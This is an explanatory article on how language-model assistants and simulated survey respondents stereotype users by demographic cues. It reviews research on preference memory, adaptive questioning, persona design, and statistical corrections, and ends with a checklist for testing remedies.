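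Assistants can also ignore cues that might have helped. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that take speech as input and found that they made limited use of age and gender cues in the speaker's voice. They mostly repeated the preferences of the text models they were built on.

### When the hints contradict the user

A user may say "I'm a man" and then ask about clothing design, a topic stereotypically associated with women. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied such conflicts with 14,000 scripted conversations and three small open models. The user opened with a greeting, which sometimes stated a trait, then asked for advice on six items. These were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people.

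The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. When users had said nothing about their race, six stereotypically Asian items raised the share of conversations in which the probe detected "Asian" from 7.4% to 98.8% in Gemma 2 and from 0% to 24.6% in Llama 3.1.

Stating a trait helped, but didn't always prevent the error. In Llama, the probe detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's interests clashed with stereotypes about their stated gender. In Gemma, stereotypes outweighed the stated identity for several groups, including White and non-binary users.

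A probe can pick up the topic of a conversation instead of a belief about the user, since a chat about miso soup involves Asian food whoever is speaking. The models' replies are better evidence. Asking a model directly what it assumes is unreliable, because users who asked about their own race or gender almost never got the stereotyped answer, yet stereotypes did appear in replies to indirect questions. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, one user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. When a user's stated gender clashed with the gender stereotypically linked to their interests, Gemma's replies to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often than when there was no clash.

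In this experiment, the stereotype conflicted with the user's stated identity rather than with a stated preference. Kantharuban and colleagues' requests included budgets and other preferences, and hints about race still affected the recommendations, but those preferences weren't designed to contradict a stereotype. No study seems to have tested such a conflict directly. In a direct test, a user could say that she dislikes romantic comedies, include cues that she is a woman, and ask for a film. Comparing the reply with replies to the same request without the cues, without the stated preference, and without either would show how far her stated preference overrides the stereotype.

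### Remembering what users like

A stated preference can override a stereotype only if the assistant remembers the preference. PrefEval, a widely used benchmark, tests this memory with 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later request, on topics from restaurants to learning styles. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) explains that the benchmark puts unrelated conversations between the preference and the request. The model then either writes a reply or tries to pick the one option out of four that fits the preference, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. PersonaMem, another benchmark, uses profiles that change over time.

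*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark called RealPref, found that even capable models got much worse at applying users' preferences as conversations grew longer and users expressed those preferences more indirectly. They had even more trouble applying a preference to a new kind of situation. Many models also failed to bring up a relevant preference on their own when they wrote a free-form reply, which is how people normally use them.

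An assistant can also do harm by applying a remembered preference everywhere. For example, a user who likes jokes and emoji probably doesn't want them in a letter to a bank about a missed payment. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models applied preferences where they belonged and where they didn't. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them more often, and neither better reasoning nor an instruction to be selective fully solved the problem. *PairPref* (2026) tests the same skill, since a model can retrieve the right memory and still be wrong to use it. An assistant that scores well only on memory may therefore caricature a user based on a single remark.

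People's stated preferences are also an incomplete guide to what they choose. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news app had listed with the articles they opened. The category a user read most was on that user's own list 77% of the time, compared with 62% for a randomly reassigned list. Clicks are an imperfect measure of preference too, because people can only open what the app shows them.

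### Does describing the user to the assistant help?

Kirk and colleagues measured how much real users gain when an assistant knows something about them. They compared four versions of a chatbot. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second had a description of the user in its prompt, based either on demographics such as age, gender and employment or on a fuller summary of the person's earlier ratings and conversations. The other two had extra training on ratings people had given two years earlier. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a separate numerical profile for each user.

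| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the standard model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with individual profiles | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the best version's advantage came from learning what people like in general, and the individual profiles added only 1.5 points. Survey predictions show a similar pattern.

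Describing the user in the prompt made people like the chatbot less, even though some participants got a larger model in this condition. This was largely because its replies were shorter, and people preferred longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, these replies were no longer reliably less likely to be a user's first choice. The average rating was 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the fuller summary, which suggests what users had said and chosen was more useful than their demographics. However, Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the kinds of prompt as minimal, and the result may not hold for much stronger models.

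People's stated preferences can stay useful for years. When participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

### When should an assistant act on a guess?

A guess based on the user's group is most useful when the assistant has little other information about the user. How confident the assistant should be before acting on it also depends on what happens if the guess is wrong.

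Age is the clearest case for acting on an uncertain guess, because treating a child as an adult can do much more harm than treating an adult as a child. Wrong guesses about taste in films have no such imbalance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model to apply stricter limits when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". For example, the model should not engage in romantic role-play with these users or encourage dangerous challenges. If exposing a child to harmful material were nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, restricting the user would do less harm on average whenever the chance that the user is a child was above 10%.

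Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against adapting replies to what a user's name suggests about them. A name can't reliably reveal someone's gender or race, but adapting to likely group differences could sometimes make replies more useful on average. They consider it reasonable to use a stored name to address the user or fill in a form. Kantharuban and colleagues think assistants should use identity only when the user wants them to, and should tell the user when they do.

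Users are wary of inferences. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated how acceptable they found several ways to personalise an assistant. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell it, such as stated preferences and ratings of replies, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer things from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 52.5. Participants found it easier to see the usefulness of inference than to feel comfortable with it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. Whether they found an inference acceptable depended on what it revealed, how the system had made it, whether the system kept it and where it might go next.

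People may even reject something they would otherwise have chosen if it is labelled for their group. In an experiment reported by the magazine Input, 51% of women chose a purple calculator over a green one, but only 24% did when the purple one was labelled "for women". *Calculators for Women* (Kim, Barasz and colleagues, 2023) found similar reactions among racial minorities when a label evoked a stereotype about them.

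These experiments tested product labels, so the effect may be different in a conversation. *Calculators for Women* reports that the reaction was weaker when the label referred to several identities at once, or when people saw a need to distinguish products by identity. The experiments still suggest a problem with the idea that assistants should always disclose when identity shaped a recommendation. "I chose this because you're a woman" could put a user off a film she would have enjoyed, but if the assistant says nothing, she can't correct a wrong assumption. An explanation based on something the user said about films would avoid the label, provided that it was the real reason.

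## What makes predictions more individual and less stereotyped?

A remedy for stereotyped predictions can bring them closer to each person's own answers, make a simulated population vary as real people do, or correct the averages for groups. Few of the remedies tested so far do more than one of these, and some improve one but make another worse. A model can predict how a person differs from others who share the same description only if it is given new information about that person.

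### Asking a few well-chosen questions

Couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment predicted each other much better after asking questions. An assistant or a survey has room for only a few questions, so they need to be ones whose answers also help predict other things.

Suppose a travel assistant has to predict whether a user would enjoy a hiking holiday, and half of all people would. Asking whether the user likes good weather would help little, because nearly everyone says yes. Asking whether they exercise outdoors would help more. If half of people do, and 80% of those would enjoy hiking compared with 20% of the rest, either answer raises the assistant's chance of guessing right from 50% to 80%. Adaptive systems do this calculation for every available question, ask the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, and repeat the process after each answer, so two users may get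 different second questions.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. The system summarises a person's answers as 32 numbers, which it uses to choose the next question and to adjust the internal activity of a small Llama model so that the model answers more as that person would. It could choose from about 131 questions per person. The last column below is an estimate based on other figures in the paper.

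| Questions asked | Share of the full questionnaire's benefit | Approximate gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 70.1% | 2.3 points |
| 8, on average | 93.5% | 3.0 points |
| All | 100% | 3.2 points |

A few questions gave nearly all of the benefit, but it was small. The language model itself seems to have limited accuracy. In a related test that used every available answer, the adjusted Llama model predicted 64.9% of withheld answers correctly. The small statistical model that produces the 32 numbers predicted 78.9% of the same answers without Llama, and 72.7% without any information about the person. It had been trained on thousands of other people's answers to the same questions, so it could predict the common answers.

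Asking only a few questions doesn't always help as much. On PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and general beliefs about the world, the system had gained 62.5% of the benefit when it stopped after about 8 of 33 questions, and a standard adaptive test did about as well.

Choosing good questions matters most for people with unusual views. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) trained a Llama model on earlier respondents' answers to political questions, then let it choose which of 20 questions to ask a new person before predicting their answers to five others. Predictions were more accurate with the chosen questions than with random ones, and the improvement was five times as large for answers that fewer than 30% of people give. The model needed training to choose well. In a game of Twenty Questions, the untrained model's choices lowered accuracy on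 the hardest items by almost 15% compared with random questions.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that ask chat users what kind of reply they want, such as how much detail to include. One system used a small statistical model, with about 12,000 parameters, that had learned which preferences tend to go together. After five questions, its replies matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. But the users were simulated, and real ones may give vaguer answers or not know what they want. The paper also cites earlier research in which leading models asked about preferences and, 29% of the time, gave replies that suited the user less well than a generic reply.

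Pollsters can also choose whom to ask. The system in Ding, Gao and colleagues' *Whom to Query for What* (2026) picks both questions and respondents, then predicts everyone else's answers from those of similar people. On one American survey, it improved predictions by more than 12% in relative terms when it could question only a tenth of the respondents. This helps pollsters learn more from a limited survey budget, but predictions for people who are never questioned still rely on other people's answers.

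### Stating probabilities instead of one answer

Asking a model for a probability, such as "70% yes", instead of a single answer adds no information about the person. Chen and colleagues found that this can make simulated populations much more realistic but only sometimes reduces stereotyping.

Probabilities are most useful for deciding whether to act on a prediction. An assistant could act on a prediction with a 95% probability and ask first when the probability is 55%. This requires the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that things given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The trained model in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* stayed close to calibrated after one, four and eight answers, and its confidence and accuracy rose together.

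A researcher who uses probabilities to simulate individual people can introduce a new error. If 60% of a group says yes, drawing each member's answer at random gives the right total. But if the researcher draws again for a second survey, only 52% of the simulated people will repeat their answer, while most real people would. The second draw treats differences between people as indecision within each person.

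The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs have developed a method that turns a model's written reactions into rating probabilities. The model describes how a simulated customer feels about a product. Software then compares the text with a reference statement for each point on a rating scale and converts the similarities into probabilities. The study tested whether the results matched the average and distribution of customers' ratings, which is what a company needs to compare products. It did not test whether they matched particular customers' answers. The researchers came from the two companies, so they had a commercial interest in the method.

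### Backstories and latent predispositions

Researchers often try to make a simulated person less stereotyped by replacing a list of labels with a life story. Real interviews improved Park and colleagues' predictions because they contained new facts about each person. A story that a model invents from the labels adds only what the model already associates with those labels.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested whether such stories make simulated Americans more realistic. When the models were given only labels, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among real people. The highest figure came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also too strongly correlated.

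Backstories, higher temperatures and instructions to avoid the party line weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Bang and colleagues' alternative gives each persona stable differences from its party. Besides the usual labels, the prompt contains three randomly drawn traits:

- how closely the person follows politics
- how much the person cares about each of six broad values, such as tradition and security
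- on which issues the person is more liberal or more conservative than others with similar politics

Personas who follow politics less closely disagree with their party more often, as research suggests real voters do. The researchers then raise the probability of each persona's most likely answers, so that the persona answers consistently, and adjust the totals to match survey results for each party.

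The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on one survey, after the same adjustment for every method. In both columns, the value for real people is 1.

| Persona | Correlation between unrelated issues | Consistency when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Labels and an instruction to avoid the party line | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Invented life story | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Invented life story, with answers made consistent | 1.65 | 0.99 |
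| Latent predispositions | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.06 | 1.00 |

When the researchers make the simulated answers as consistent as people's, the excess correlation that the life stories seemed to remove returns. Over ten days, 8.1% of real answers moved to the other side of an issue, compared with 15% to 18% of simulated answers under the usual remedies and 7.4% with latent predispositions. A simulated panel that used the usual remedies would therefore show changes of opinion that never happened. Stable but irrelevant details, such as hobbies, worked much less well than latent predispositions. Even with latent predispositions, simulated people reacted several times too strongly to news stories, and with GPT-6.1-Sol the method did worse than the best alternative after adjustment to each party's results.

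Giving personas latent predispositions makes a simulated population more realistic, but it doesn't make predictions about individuals more accurate. The researchers choose at random the issues on which each persona disagrees with its party, so a simulated Republican may be liberal on taxes when the real person is liberal on abortion. To predict a particular person's views, a model needs information about where that person actually disagrees with their party, which again requires asking them.

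### Choosing what to include

Even accurate information about a person can produce a caricature if the model applies it to every topic. Xu and colleagues gave Llama each person's answers to 18 questions about the world in general, such as whether it is safe, and had it write that person's opinions on other topics. It repeated those general beliefs in 77.6% of its texts. For example, one person thought modern medical treatments often create as many problems as they solve, but the model wrote that this person saw the world as a safe place and admired medical progress.

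Several findings favour giving a model selected, relevant facts about a person over giving it everything. In Zhang and Ma's *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted personality answers nearly as well from the most relevant facts as from the full record, and occasionally better. They did worse with demographics alone. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* describes a system that selects relevant facts automatically. For each new question, it identifies what the answer may depend on, then searches the person's earlier answers for evidence.

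*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that personal details should help most on questions that divide people. When nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is usually right, and each added detail could move the model away from it.

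Xu and colleagues found this trade-off on PrimeX. Putting a person's answers in the prompt raised accuracy by 15.4 points where the person disagreed with the majority, but lowered it by 7.8 points where the person agreed. Because people usually agree with the majority, the overall gain was only 1.1 points. Adjusting the model's internal activity raised accuracy less on minority views (11.2 points) but also lowered it less on majority views (3.7 points), for an overall gain of 2.0 points.

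### Training on survey distributions

Training on published survey results can correct a model's predictions about groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million sets of group results from about 40 countries. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how the answers of a group, such as women or people over 65, differ from it.

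On 278 questions kept out of training, the trained model had an error of about 4.5%, meaning that this share of a group's answers would have to change for the prediction to match the real result. The error was 5.1% for a statistical model that used each group's typical difference from the national result, and 5.6% when every group was assumed to match the nation. Almost all of these questions came from survey series that the trained model had seen in training. In a separate comparison on new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more accurate than the trained model, with errors of 3.7% and 3.3% compared with its 4.7%.

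An earlier version also shows when a model should use the average without adjusting it. On a transport company's survey, its adjustments for groups made the predictions worse than the national figures. After checking these adjustments against half of the survey's questions, the system used the national figures in nearly every remaining case. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released the model or its training data.

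This method predicts only how groups answer, so even a perfect version would give everyone with the same labels the same probabilities. Training on individuals' answers can distinguish between people who share those labels, but it can also restore variety without correctly predicting who holds which view, as happened with Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

### Correcting predictions with human answers

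A sample of real answers can show how far to trust a model's predictions about individuals. Suppose a model predicts that someone would rate a film 80 out of 100, and the item mean is 50. The predicted deviation is 30 points. Researchers compare predicted with real deviations in a sample of other people and fit a line through them. If the slope is 0.3, people whom the model places 30 points above the average are really about 9 points above it. The corrected prediction is:

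50 + 0.3 × (80 − 50) = 59

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves predictions towards the average. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 25 for real ratings and 20 for the model's predictions.

| Prediction | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original prediction | 20 | 28.0 |
| Item mean for everyone | 0 | 25.0 |
| Corrected prediction | 6 | 24.3 |

The correction takes the model from less accurate than the item mean to slightly more accurate. It makes predictions worse for some people, such as someone who would have rated the film 80, but total error falls because most people given that prediction would have rated the film lower. The corrected predictions also vary far less than real ratings, so anyone who treated them as a simulated population would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone agrees.

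Shrinkage doesn't remove stereotyping either. Multiplying every deviation by 0.3 reduces the differences between groups and within them by the same factor, so the share of variation between groups stays the same. If the model exaggerates differences between groups more than differences within them, researchers need a smaller slope for the part of the prediction that comes from the group.

A small sample may also give an unreliable slope. With 100 people and the figures above, the estimate could easily fall between about 0.06 and 0.54. Combining similar questions makes the estimate more precise if the same slope applies to all of them.

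Zhang and Ma tested two ways to correct models' answers to personality questions. Forcing the answers to match the human distribution consistently lowered their correlation with individuals' answers. Correcting each question's average almost eliminated errors in average trait scores but barely changed those correlations, which don't depend on the average.

More elaborate corrections need more data. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a separate model to predict people's answers in Twin-2K-500 from the question, facts about the person and the answers of eight language models. Range-scaled accuracy rose from 76.4% for GPT-4o alone to 84.5%. But the same method reached 81.8% without any language model's answers, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the human data. They trained the model on a random 80% of the answers, which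 would normally include many other people's answers to each test question. The result therefore applies to filling gaps in a large survey, and is little evidence of how well the method would work on new questions or with small samples.

### A short test

Anyone who wants to know whether a remedy works can test it on people and questions that played no part in developing it.

1. **Compare it with simple predictions.** Score the most common answer, the item mean and a regression on the person's demographics in the same way as the model. Calculate all three from other people's answers. A model that can't beat them may still be useful for a question nobody has answered yet, but it hasn't shown that it knows the person.

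2. **Correlate across people.** For each question, check whether people with higher predictions give higher answers. Then give each person someone else's predictions, as Ahn and colleagues did. If the correlation survives, it doesn't come from knowledge of the individual.

3. **Compare the groups.** Calculate the between-group share, the gap between groups and the spread within them, for both the predictions and an equally large sample of real people. A simulated population should match all three. Best guesses about individuals should match the gap but vary less within each group, so their between-group share will be too high.

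4. **Score atypical members separately.** Pick out the answers that differ from the most common one in the person's group. Always guessing the most common answer gets all of these wrong and all the others right, so report both figures and the total. Xu and colleagues did this using the majority of the whole sample. On PrimeX, their system was right about only 24.4% of the answers that went against the majority.
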